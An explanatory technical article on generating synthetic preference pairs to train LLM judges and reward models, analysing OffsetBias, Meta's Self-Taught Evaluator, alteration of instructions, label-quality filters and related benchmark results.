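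*AIR* (2025) supports this advice with an experiment on training language models directly on preference pairs. Half of the answers came from an earlier version of the model and half from other sources. The trained model did worse when one group supplied all the chosen answers and the other all the rejected ones than when the chosen and rejected answers each included both groups. This happened whichever group supplied the rejected answers. The researchers suspected that the model had learned superficial differences between the sources, though they didn't test this directly.

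Overcorrection has since turned up in real reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models wrong answers to school mathematics problems, along with short and long versions of the right answers. An older model scored the long versions higher. Several recent models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, were more likely to score a wrong answer above the right one when the right one was long. Fein and colleagues didn't examine the OffsetBias pairs separately, so their results don't show whether those pairs cause overcorrection.

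The OffsetBias reward model does not seem to have developed a strong preference for shorter answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared it with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The model agreed with the voters 59.1% of the time, slightly less often than a rule based only on length, which scored 59.8%. When the voters had preferred the shorter answer, the model agreed with them 54.0% of the time. A model that strongly preferred shorter answers would have scored much higher on those votes than on the rest.

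The OffsetBias reward model did better on questions with checkable answers, where the right and wrong answers came from the same model, ranking third of 16 judges and reward models. Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B and had people compare the results. The copy trained with the OffsetBias model came fourth of the nine, scoring 1200 on the Arena's rating scale against 1178 for the untrained model. FsfairX was not among the nine, so the experiment can't show how much the new pairs contributed. But any resulting bias against polished answers did not stop the reward model from being useful.

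Liu and colleagues at Skywork, a Chinese AI company, used the pairs much as Park and colleagues had recommended. All 8,504 went into a mixture of 82,000 pairs, making up about a tenth of it. The larger of their two reward models ranked first on RewardBench in autumn 2024. The smaller one still scored only 46.6% on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was better presented, so a tenth of the data was not enough to remove its preference for polished answers.

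## August 2024: Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator

The OffsetBias judge named the better answer without giving reasons. A judge that reasons in writing before its verdict needs examples of reasoning to learn from, and these take people longer to produce than a vote. A month after OffsetBias, Wang and colleagues at Meta published a way to get the examples from the judge itself. When a pair is built so that one answer is known to be worse, a program can check any verdict on that pair. The judge can therefore write many judgments of the same pair, and its developers can train it on one that reached the right verdict.

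They called the trained judge the Self-Taught Evaluator. Its training used no human preference labels and no closed model such as GPT-4.

### The procedure, with an example

The answers are written by one open model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct from the French company Mistral. The judge's training starts from another, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is called the seed model. The paper includes one training pair but not the altered instruction behind it, so the train example in the following steps is invented.

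1. Mixtral sorts requests from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, into categories such as coding, creative writing and reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept the 20,582 requests in the reasoning category because they expected these to be hard. Let one of them, x, be "A train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?"
2. Mixtral answers x in the usual way: "Two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, and another 35 minutes makes it 12:15. The train arrives at 12:15." This is the chosen answer.
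3. Mixtral then reads x and the chosen answer under a single prompt with two tasks. It has to write an altered instruction x′ that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to x, and then a high-quality answer that suits x′ but not x. Here x′ might be "A train has to arrive at 9:40 and the trip takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When must it leave?" The answer is "Two hours before 9:40 is 7:40, and another 35 minutes makes it 7:05. The train must leave at 7:05." This becomes the rejected answer to x.
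4. A program puts the two answers under x in random order and calls them A and B. Say the 7:05 answer becomes A, so the right verdict is B.
5. The current judge writes 15 judgments of the pair, each with some reasoning and a verdict. Say 11 of them end in B and four in A.
6. The program discards the four and picks one of the 11 at random. If all 15 had ended in A, it would have dropped the pair. It also balances the whole set, so that A and B are the right verdict equally often.
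7. Llama-3-70B-Instruct trains on the result. It learns to write the selected judgment when it reads x and the two answers.
8. The new judge takes over at step 5, and the next round of training starts again from the original Llama. Only the judgments carry over from the old judge to the new one.

In the first round, Mixtral also wrote the judgments, so strictly speaking the judge taught itself only from the second round on.

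Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow with each round, because a better judge gets at least one verdict right on more of the pairs. Pairs that the first judge always got wrong could be added in later rounds.

Unlike the difficulty filters of LLMBar and OffsetBias, this filter keeps easy pairs and discards those the current judge never gets right. This removes some of the hardest pairs, but also some with wrong labels, which the older filters tended to keep. It can't remove all the mislabeled pairs, because a pair is kept if even one of the judge's 15 verdicts matches its label.

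### Fewer checks than in OffsetBias

Mixtral wrote both answers in each of Meta's pairs, so style reveals much less about which answer was rejected than it does in the off-topic pairs of OffsetBias, where GPT-4 wrote every rejected answer. The styles may still differ slightly, because Mixtral wrote the chosen answer from a plain request and the rejected one from a longer prompt that included another answer.

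Mixtral saw the chosen answer when it wrote the rejected one, which probably makes the rejected one harder to spot. It could match the chosen answer's length, layout and phrasing without giving the same answer. For OffsetBias, GPT-4 wrote the off-target answers without seeing the chosen ones, and its answers could be much longer than those.

Meta did not check that the two instructions asked for different things. OffsetBias had GPT-4 confirm this in a separate step, whereas Meta's prompt only stated it as a condition for the model writing the pair. Suppose Mixtral had changed the question about the train to "What time is it 155 minutes after 9:40?" The wording is quite different, but the answer is still 12:15, so the pair would have had two right answers, one of them labelled wrong.

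The pair printed in the paper has this defect. A user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers give 35% and lay out the same arithmetic in the same lines, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The accompanying judgment gives both answers full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, but puts the first one point ahead for "contextual understanding", on the grounds that its wording is more specific.

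The second answer is at least as good as the first. If anything, "increase" is the more exact word for going from 12,000 to 16,200. But a judgment qualifies for training if it reaches the expected verdict, whatever its reasons. A judge trained on many such examples will learn to find a reason for preferring one of two equally good answers. We can't tell from one printed example how common such cases are, though the team presumably considered it typical.

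### Results over five rounds

The table gives accuracy in percent. HelpSteer2 is Nvidia's collection of answers that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the judge has to pick the answer with the higher total rating. The HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench figures are averages over both orders of presenting the two answers.

| Judge | RewardBench overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
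|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

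The rise from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench slightly overstates the gain, because the two figures are averaged differently. The seed model's score comes from Lambert and colleagues, who at the time also counted a fifth category of older test sets at half weight. The later scores are plain averages of the four categories in the table. Averaged that way, the seed model scores 76.1%, and the gain is 12.3 points instead of 12.9. GPT-4's 84.3%, which Wang and colleagues quote for comparison, likewise becomes 85.9%, which is still below the trained judge's score.

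Of the 12.3-point gain, Chat Hard contributed 6.3 points and Safety 5.6. Reasoning added only 0.6, although every training pair came from a reasoning request, and Chat lowered the total slightly. Between rounds 1 and 5, the overall score rose by 4.4 points, 3.8 of them from Chat Hard. Reasoning fell from 82.6% to 81.0% over the same rounds.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the next version of the seed model, scored 82.2% with no training as a judge. The model update alone therefore gave about half the overall improvement that the Self-Taught Evaluator's training did. It raised Chat Hard by 10.8 points, Safety by 7.1 and Reasoning by 6.7, while five rounds of training on altered instructions raised Reasoning by only 2.5. The newer model's 85.2% on Reasoning was higher than the Self-Taught Evaluator's score in any round.

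The gain on MT-Bench is about one point, less than the score fluctuated between rounds. Results by topic suggest that the judge changed more than this average shows. Agreement with human voters rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding conversations, but fell from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play and from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing. This pattern would make sense for a judge trained only on reasoning requests. But the coding score ranged from 75.8% to 82.6% over the five rounds, so differences of a few points on one topic are not reliable.

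Training did not make the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. On RewardBench, the judge from round 5 scored 91.1% when the right answer always came second and 85.5% when it always came first. Its position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose from 56.5% to 60.6%, but only because it got more pairs right. Those two figures and the average accuracies in the table imply that the seed model changed its verdict on 18% of the HelpSteer2 pairs when the answers swapped places, and the trained judge on about 21%. Shuffling the answers and balancing the labels were apparently not enough to correct this. The OffsetBias judge, which saw every new pair in both orders during training, became clearly more consistent.

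Wang and colleagues also sampled 32 verdicts from the final judge on each pair of answers and took the most common one. This raised the RewardBench score to 88.7% and agreement on MT-Bench to 79.5%, a small gain for generating 32 times as much text.

### Human labels and other training data

The team trained the same seed model for one round on several kinds of data, each time keeping only judgments that matched the label. The table compares the altered instructions with other ways of getting labelled pairs, which helps show what they contributed. The scores are from RewardBench, with the seed model's overall score recalculated from the four categories.

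| Source of the pairs | Overall (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (seed model) | 76.1 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Altered instructions, reasoning requests | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| Altered instructions, coding requests | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Right and wrong solutions to school mathematics | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Human votes on which answer is less harmful | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
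| Human ratings from HelpSteer2 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

After one round of training, the human ratings from HelpSteer2 were the best source of data, two points ahead of the altered instructions. The two sources did about equally well on Chat Hard, but the human ratings did much better on Reasoning. HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 annotations, while the altered-instruction set was built from 20,582 requests, so a human-labelled pair probably helped more than a synthetic one.

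Further rounds reversed the order. Training on HelpSteer2's human ratings gave 86.3% in round 2 and 87.0% in rounds 3 and 4, while training on altered instructions reached 87.7% in round 4. That 0.7-point lead came entirely from Chat and Chat Hard, and the judge trained on human ratings was still 2.9 points ahead on Reasoning and 1.1 ahead on Safety. Wang and colleagues concluded that their method did better than human labels. It would be fairer to say that it roughly matched a modest set of human labels overall, with much less human work, and produced a judge with different strengths.

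The team also trained judges on mixtures of the synthetic pairs and the human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2. They tried five ratios, and the scores ranged from 83.3% to 85.8% with no visible pattern. The two best mixtures, one with twice as many human-labelled pairs as synthetic ones and the other with five times as many synthetic ones, beat HelpSteer2 alone by 0.2 points. In another test, the team trained a judge on HelpSteer2 first, then used it to write judgments of the synthetic pairs for further training. This gave 87.0% after one round and 86.6% after the next.

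The same HelpSteer2 ratings can also train a judge that writes no reasoning. Nvidia used them to train a reward model built on Llama 3 70B, which scored 88.8%, slightly more than the Self-Taught Evaluator with 32 votes per pair.

Surprisingly, altering coding instructions left the judge slightly worse on Chat Hard than the seed model, while altering reasoning instructions improved it by nearly 12 points. So the recipe alone does not teach a judge to spot off-target answers of every kind, and the choice of requests also matters. Most of WildChat's reasoning requests are in plain language, like those in Chat Hard, and a judge may learn to notice a mismatch between a question and an answer in prose without learning to notice one between a specification and a program, or the reverse.

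### Against direct corruption

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compared altered instructions with direct corruption, using the same reasoning requests and the same training. They changed only step 3, where a new prompt showed the model x and the chosen answer and told it to write a worse version of that answer. The new version had to resemble the original closely but be less helpful, less correct, less coherent or more verbose, and the model could choose among these faults. In the train example, it might have changed 12:15 to 12:05 or padded the explanation with remarks about timetables.

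The judge trained on answers to altered instructions scored 83.8% on RewardBench, 7.7 points above the seed model. Training on directly corrupted answers instead produced a score of 80.7%, an improvement of 4.6 points, which is more than half the gain from altered instructions.

This is the cleanest comparison of the two methods from 2024, but it is a single run on a single benchmark. The paper reports scores of 83.5%, 83.8% and 83.9% for one round of training on altered reasoning requests in different experiments, which suggests that a gap of three points is more than noise. However, other choices in the recipe had effects just as large. The score fell from 83.9% to 80.0% when Llama instead of Mixtral wrote the first round of judgments on Mixtral's answers.

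The corruption prompt was also simple. A judge can detect two of its four faults, incoherence and verbosity, without reading the instruction, so some of the pairs must have rewarded the kind of shortcut that the method was meant to avoid. OffsetBias, which used more detailed prompts and checked the answers, had improved a judge through direct corruption on tests where off-topic answers hardly helped. Meta's experiment is therefore evidence that altered instructions work better than a careless form of direct corruption, but it did not compare them with a careful one.

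Another reason not to read the 3.1 points as a general advantage is that Chat Hard makes up a quarter of the overall score. A difference of about 12 points there would produce the whole gap even if the two judges were equally good at everything else. A difference of that size is quite plausible, since the judges in the table above that trained on mathematics, coding and harmlessness scored 12 to 15 points lower on Chat Hard than the one that trained on altered reasoning requests. The off-topic pairs in OffsetBias had also helped mainly on LLMBar.

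### What is in Chat Hard

Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 226 are LLMBar's Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, which are built almost exactly like Meta's training pairs. The main difference is that the related instructions for Neighbor came from a search. Because these pairs make up about half of the test, a high score on it may only mean that the judge was trained on similar pairs.

Lambert and colleagues scored the seed model on each part of Chat Hard, which makes it possible to work out where its mistakes were.

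| Part of Chat Hard | Pairs | Seed model's accuracy (%) | Mistakes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 32.5 | 90 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 57.6 | 39 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 83.0 | 17 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 71.3 | 13 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 55.4 | 21 |
| MT-Bench, answers with similar ratings | 37 | 81.1 | 7 |

The seed model made about 187 mistakes on Chat Hard, 129 of them on Neighbor and GPTInst, the parts with off-target answers. Five rounds of training raised its accuracy from 58.9% to 84.2%, or about 115 more correct verdicts. The other four parts had only 58 mistakes, so at least 57 or so of the added correct verdicts must have been on pairs with off-target answers. If the judge improved only on those pairs, all 115 were on them.

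At least half of the gain on Chat Hard, and possibly all of it, thus comes from items that closely resemble the training pairs. These items are 226 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and they account for between three and six points of the 12.3-point overall gain. The weighting magnifies their effect because the four categories count equally, though Chat Hard is less than a third the size of Reasoning.

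The objection has limits, because answering the wrong question is a real fault and a judge that learns to catch it has learned something useful, even if RewardBench gives the skill a great deal of weight. The comparison with HelpSteer2 also counts against the idea that the judge merely learned how such pairs look. HelpSteer2 has no altered instructions, yet one round of training on it raised the Chat Hard score to 70.0%, about as high as altered instructions did. Either kind of data can apparently teach a judge to pay attention to the request. Altered instructions did better only in the later rounds, reaching 84.2%, compared with 77.2% after four rounds on HelpSteer2's human ratings.

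The Safety score rose from 69.2% to 91.5%. Of the 740 Safety pairs, 490 call for a refusal and 250 for help with a harmless request that contains an alarming word. Nothing in a set of altered reasoning questions resembles these pairs, so the rise at first seems like much better evidence of a general improvement.

However, almost any training as a judge had a similar effect. Training on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems raised Safety by 10 points, and training on altered coding requests raised it by 16. The Safety gain also depended on which models wrote the data. After one round, Safety was 85.7% when Mixtral wrote both the answers and the judgments, 85.0% when Llama wrote both, and only 72.8% when Mixtral wrote the answers and Llama wrote the judgments. Chat Hard rose by 7 to 11 points in all three cases. The Chat Hard gain seems to come from the pairs themselves,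 while the Safety gain has more to do with learning to write judgments, and perhaps with which model's judgments are used for training.

HelpSteer2 is the best test of whether the judge became better at judging ordinary answers, because its labels come from people who rated answers to the actual request, and the judge had not trained on those labels. Average accuracy rose moderately, from 65.5% to 71.0%, and three of the 5.5 points came in the first round. The judge trained on direct corruption has no HelpSteer2 score, so training on answers rewritten to be worse might have raised accuracy as much. Still, the 5.5-point gain is a more realistic estimate of the general benefit than the 12 or 13 points on RewardBench.

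Other judges of the time show the same pattern. In RewardBench scores that Skywork published in September 2024, Meta's judge got 84.0% on Chat Hard and 82.5% on Reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter OffsetBias judge got 80.3% and 76.4%. GPT-4o scored higher on Reasoning (86.6%) than on Chat Hard (76.1%), as did an 8-billion-parameter judge from Salesforce (95.1% and 77.7%). The Salesforce judge's overall score was within a tenth of a point of Meta's, at about a ninth of the size. According to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), it belongs to a family trained on 680,000 preference pairs, so it needed far more data than Meta's judge to reach that score.

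Liu and colleagues at Skywork also had doubts about RewardBench, even though their larger reward model was then the only one above 90% on Chat Hard. They wrote that it was unclear whether high scores on the benchmark reflected better reward signals or overfitting.

### Limits, and what Meta released

Wang and colleagues list several limits of their method. It needs a seed model that can already judge reasonably well, because a model that never reaches the right verdict produces nothing to train on. Such a model has normally been trained on human preferences, so "without human labels" applies only to the judge's training, not to the seed model's. The experiments used only a 70-billion-parameter seed, so they did not show whether small models could be trained the same way. Judges that write out their reasoning are also slower and more expensive to run than reward models, and the paper measures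 accuracy but not computing cost.

The judge is also limited to comparing two answers. It can't give a single answer a mark out of ten, which is often more convenient for filtering data or rewarding a model during training. Later researchers used the same kind of pairs for scoring single answers.

In October 2024, Meta (2024) released a model, the synthetic data and the code. The released judge differs from the one in the paper in two ways. Its name on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows that it starts from Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3. Meta also trained it with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of better outputs relative to worse ones. The released judge therefore presumably learned from judgments with wrong verdicts as well as right ones, whereas the procedure in the paper discards the wrong ones. Because of these differences, the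 released model's scores are weak evidence of how well the original recipe would have done.

Meta reported that the judge was among the best at agreeing with human evaluators on AlpacaEval, a public ranking of chatbots, and ran 7 to 10 times faster than the ranking's standard GPT-4 judge. The release made it easy for anyone with an open model and a list of user requests to copy the method and produce thousands of labelled pairs, with the synthetic data as an example.

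## How the instruction is altered, and how close the wrong answer stays to a right one

Anyone who copies Meta's recipe has to decide how to alter each request, and the quality of the labels depends on that decision. The altered request has to stay close to the original but differ enough that a good answer to it is not also a good answer to the original. The number of changed words is a poor measure of whether it does both.

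### When the label holds

Let A(x) be the set of acceptable answers to the original instruction x, and A(x′) the set of acceptable answers to the altered one. A sound pair meets three conditions:

- The chosen answer is in A(x).
- The rejected answer is not in A(x).
- The rejected answer is in A(x′).

The two conditions about A(x) make the label correct. The condition about A(x′) keeps the pair difficult to judge, because an answer that fails its own instruction may look so bad that a judge can reject it without reading x. Each condition failed in at least one of LLMBar's candidates: a chosen answer gave the wrong surface area for a cube, a question about remorse was reworded as one about guilt, and GPT-4 made a riddle unsolvable, which left A(x′) empty.

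Suppose x is "Explain in under 100 words why bread dough rises."

If x′ adds a requirement, such as a comparison with a balloon, A(x′) lies inside A(x), so every good answer to x′ is also a good answer to x and the label is false. Most users wouldn't mind the comparison, though a very strict marker might, since judges following LLMBar's rules mark down answers that contain more than the user asked for. A judge trained on such pairs would learn to penalize harmless detail.

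If x′ drops or loosens a requirement, A(x) lies inside A(x′), and the label is correct only if the answer happens to violate x. Suppose x′ raises the word limit to 150. An answer of 130 words is too long for x, but one of 95 words meets both limits. How often the label is wrong depends on what the model writing the answers tends to produce. If its answers usually run to about 90 words, most of the labels will be false, even though the two instructions plainly differ.

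If x′ replaces a requirement in x with an incompatible one, any good answer to x′ is wrong for x. For example, no text is both under 100 words and between 150 and 200 words long. Real replacements are seldom strictly incompatible with the original. "Explain it to a child" and "explain it to a baker" seem to conflict, but a plain and accurate explanation could suit both.

A label is also less likely to be false when A(x) is small. "What is 7 × 8?" has one right answer, and almost any change to the numbers gives a question whose answer is wrong for the original (14 × 4 is an exception). "Write a poem about autumn" has many good answers, and a poem written for a request about falling leaves may well be one of them. Meta's choice of reasoning requests therefore probably reduced the number of false labels.

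### From a paraphrase to an unrelated request

The table lists five ways to alter the request about bread dough, from the closest to the most distant. The last column is an estimate because the example is invented.

| Change | Altered instruction | Is a good answer to it wrong for the original? | How easy is the pair for a judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What makes bread dough rise? Stay below 100 words." | No | Impossible, because both answers are right |
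| Changed limit | "Explain in under 150 words why bread dough rises." | Only if it has 100 words or more | Hard, because the judge has to count |
| Reversed question | "Explain in under 100 words why bread dough sometimes fails to rise." | Usually | Fairly hard, because the subject and vocabulary are the same |
| Swapped subject | "Explain in under 100 words why a sponge cake rises." | Yes | Fairly easy, because "cake" is not in the request |
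| Unrelated request | "Explain in under 100 words how to renew a passport." | Yes | Trivial |

The reversed question is usually but not always safe, because a good answer may explain the normal case before the failure, as in "Yeast makes the gas that lifts the dough, so dead yeast leaves it flat." The first half of that sentence answers the original request. The off-target answer is still worse, but by less than the label implies.

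Swapping the subject of an instruction can fail to produce a wrong answer at all. Suppose x asks why bread dough rises. Sponge cake rises because of beaten air and baking powder, so an explanation of sponge cake is a wrong answer to x. But pizza dough also rises because of yeast, so an explanation written for pizza dough would be a perfectly good answer to x as long as it never mentions pizza. Both swaps change the same part of the sentence, so you need to know about baking to tell which one produces a wrong answer.

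The most useful pairs are probably those with a reversed question or a closely related subject, because the judge has to read the request to get them right and the label is usually correct. Pairs with a changed length limit test counting instead, since a judge may understand that the limit is 100 words and still misjudge whether an answer has 95 or 105.

### Controls on the distance

LLMBar, OffsetBias and Meta's training set used five controls in total. Most are checks on the instructions, although the label depends on the answers.

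| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ceiling | Excludes instructions whose meanings are too similar by an embedding model's measure | Requests in different words that share an answer |
| Conditions in the prompt | Tell the writing model what kind of x′ or answer to produce | Any case where the model fails to comply |
| Showing the writer the chosen answer | Helps it match the length, layout and phrasing | Answers that match so well that they are also right |
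| Distinctness check | Has a model confirm that x and x′ ask for different things | Added or loosened requirements |
| Difficulty filter | Removes pairs that existing judges get right | False labels, which it tends to keep |

A similarity ceiling can also exclude good pairs. The sentences about dough that rises and dough that fails to rise share nearly all their words, so an embedding model may rate them as too similar, although their answers differ. A ceiling also doesn't exclude pairs that are too far apart. The search for LLMBar's Neighbor set returned the closest instruction below the ceiling, however distant it was. In a small collection, the closest match for a question about bread might be one about soup.

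Zeng and colleagues' prompt for GPTInst required that a correct answer to x′ be incorrect for x, which must be true for the label to be right. Meta's prompt required that x′ not be "semantically identical" to x. Loosening a word limit would meet that requirement, even though a correct answer to x′ could then also be correct for x. Meta's prompt also asked for an answer that would be bad for x, but the same model had to write that answer and decide whether it was bad enough.

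OffsetBias's distinctness check has a similar gap. A request with an added balloon or 50 extra words no longer asks "the same thing" as the original, so it would probably pass.

Numeric limits on the answers themselves are rarer. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less sensitive to length and formatting, has one. It rewrites chosen answers to be shorter or plainer, and by default it keeps a rewrite only if its token overlap with the original is at least 0.55 (tokens are words or pieces of words). This minimum is meant to preserve the answer's content. An off-target answer has to change the content, so someone creating one could use a minimum overlap to keep the wording close but would need another check that the answer is wrong.

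The most direct control is to test the finished answer against x. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, from a team at Huawei, describes one way to do this. The team started with single answers already labelled as passing or failing a criterion. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a counterpart to each answer with the opposite label, keeping the style, length and topic as close as possible. A different model, DeepSeek-R1, then compared the two answers in both orders. If either verdict disagreed with the intended label, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried again, up to a fixed number of times.

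This is direct corruption, since the request never changes, but the check would work equally well for off-target answers. It also rejects many pairs in which both answers are equally good. If the checking model picks between them at random, it agrees with the label in both orders only a quarter of the time, and if it always picks the first answer, it never agrees in both. Repeated attempts give a tied pair more chances to pass.

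### How a difficulty filter collects false labels

Most of the pairs that a difficulty filter discards have true labels, so the share of false labels among the remaining pairs rises.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs have false labels because both answers are equally good. The judge is right on 80% of the 950 sound pairs and picks at random on the 50 tied ones. The filter keeps only the pairs the judge gets wrong, which are 190 sound pairs and 25 tied ones. False labels therefore rise from 5% of the set to about 12%.

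A more accurate judge increases the share of false labels. If it is right on 95% of the sound pairs, only about 48 sound pairs remain alongside the same 25 tied pairs, so about a third of the labels are false. If the supposedly wrong answers in the 50 bad pairs were better than the chosen ones, this judge would disagree with 95% of those labels, and half of the final set would be mislabelled.

Park and colleagues used a milder rule for OffsetBias, discarding a pair only if two judges both judged it correctly. With two independent judges that are each right 80% of the time, the share of false labels in the example would rise from 5% to about 10%. The real share in OffsetBias is unknown because it depends on how many false labels the earlier checks had missed.

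It therefore makes sense to check labels after the difficulty filter, when there are fewer pairs to check and a larger share of them are mislabeled. Zeng and colleagues did this when they corrected LLMBar by hand. Park and colleagues ran their yes/no checks first, so most of the pairs GPT-4 read were easy ones that the filter then discarded.

### What a 15-sample agreement filter keeps

Meta's filter works the other way round: a pair survives if at least one of the judge's 15 judgments agrees with the label. If each judgment agrees with probability p, all 15 disagree with probability (1 − p)^15, so

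P(the pair survives) = 1 − (1 − p)^15.

This gives 14% for p = 0.01, 54% for p = 0.05 and 96% for p = 0.20. The filter is very lenient, since a pair has a 50% chance of passing even when the judge agrees with its label only about once in 22 attempts.

The formula assumes that the 15 judgments are independent and have the same p. That is reasonable for a single pair, because the judge writes each judgment separately from the same prompt, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. Putting the average p of a whole data set into the formula is wrong, because p can differ between pairs. If the judge agrees with each label 20% of the time, 96% of the pairs survive. If it always agrees with a fifth of the labels and never with the rest, the average p is the same, but only 20% of the pairs survive.

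The filter can remove a pair whose label is clearly false, but not one whose answers are tied. If the off-target answer is obviously better, a competent judge will almost never prefer the other, so p will be close to zero. If both answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, p is 0.5, and the chance that all 15 judgments disagree with the label is about 1 in 33,000. Paraphrases and added requirements produce ties, so the filter misses the most likely kind of false label.

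When two answers seem equally good, a judge with position bias may choose whichever comes first. The pair then stays in the training data only if the program happened to put the answer labelled as better first, and the judge trains on a verdict that its own bias produced. This may be one reason the Self-Taught Evaluator remained sensitive to answer order, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

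Requiring a majority of the 15 judgments to agree would remove about half of the ties and 99.6% of the pairs with p = 0.20. Many of the latter would be sound but difficult pairs, the most useful kind for training the judge. A low p may mean either that the label is wrong or that the judge is weak, and no threshold can distinguish the two. That would take a better judge or a different question, such as whether the rejected answer would be acceptable on its own.

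### Are closer pairs better?

Few papers measure how close the wrong answers are to right ones. The papers on LLMBar, OffsetBias and the Self-Taught Evaluator don't report the overlap in wording or meaning between chosen and rejected answers. No published experiment seems to have compared judges trained on different kinds of alteration, such as reversed questions and swapped subjects, while keeping everything else the same.

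Length is the best documented difference. Park and colleagues deliberately made most of OffsetBias's rejected answers longer than the chosen ones. They also grouped LLMBar's pairs by how much longer the wrong answer was, and found that length began to mislead a judge trained on existing data once the wrong answer was more than about twice as long as the right one. They therefore kept the two answers in each EvalBiasBench pair within a factor of two in length, except in the pairs meant to test length bias. The same limit would be easy to apply to training pairs.

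Judges' accuracy is a rougher measure of closeness. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 did worse on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, which use retrieved instructions, than on its GPTInst pairs. That doesn't prove that retrieved instructions make harder pairs, because the two sets also differ in which models wrote the answers.

The Huawei experiment offers some support for close pairs. The team trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six yes/no criteria, such as whether an answer contains invented facts. Training on single labelled answers gave an average score of 87.9, and adding the close pairs raised it to 90.4. The score is macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two labels equal weight. The gains ranged from about one point for unsafe content to 4.7 points for invented facts. The experiment didn't include more distant pairs, so the improvement could have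 come from comparing any two answers, or from having more training examples.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some researchers who train chatbots on preference pairs try to make the rejected answer much worse than the chosen one, while others prefer minimal differences. The paper proposes instead that the rejected answers reflect the particular change that training should make to the model. For a judge, that would mean paired answers that differ mainly in how well they fit the request.

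*DCRM* (2025) turns a similar idea into a number, also for training chatbots. It measures the distance between two answers by counting the edits that turn one into the other and by comparing the probabilities a reference model assigns them. It then divides the chosen answer's lead in reward-model score by that distance. A high value means that much of the difference between the answers is in quality.

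Neither of the printed examples from 2024 would do well by this measure. Meta's two answers about the difference between 12,000 and 16,200 are nearly identical in wording, but neither is better. OffsetBias's lists about energy and water do differ in quality, but they also differ in length, layout and tone. The measure has a weakness for this purpose, because it relies on a reward model to identify the better answer. If the reward model scores the polished off-target answer higher, the measure would give its lowest values to the pairs that could correct that error.

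### Breaking exactly one requirement: a test in search

The most detailed study of close wrong examples comes from research on search engines. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever, a model that turns a query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. A retriever learns from queries each paired with a relevant document and several irrelevant ones, called negatives. Developers usually find negatives by searching the collection for documents that share many words with the query but that nobody has marked as relevant. Some of these are actually relevant, and judges' training pairs have the same labelling problem.

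Zhang and colleagues had a language model write negatives instead. They treated relevance as a list of requirements, all of which a document must meet, and aimed for negatives that broke exactly one. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads the query and the relevant document and lists what the query requires, such as naming the enzyme responsible for a reaction or describing events from 2019.
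2. For each important requirement, it plans two or three ways to break it. It can substitute a related entity (a sibling enzyme), drift to a neighbouring question (the enzyme's structure instead of its function) or violate a constraint (events from 2017).
3. It writes a document for each plan, imitating the style of real documents from the collection.

These changes closely resemble the swapped subject, the altered question and the changed limit in the bread example.

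The team trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on about 9,000 to 10,000 queries from each of four data sets. The table gives its scores from 0 to 100, which are higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Negatives for each query | Chinese web search | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
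| 15 found by word search | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Only written ones, plain prompt | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Only written ones, one requirement broken | 34.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| 15 found and 3 written, plain prompt | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 | 63.1 |
| 15 found and 3 written, one requirement broken, with a training correction | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 | 66.6 |

Using only machine-written negatives ruined the retriever, even when each one broke only a single requirement. The relevant documents were real, so the retriever could succeed in training by recognising machine-written text. This didn't help in the test, where every document was real. Adding just three plainly written negatives to 15 found ones lowered the average score by 1.6 points.

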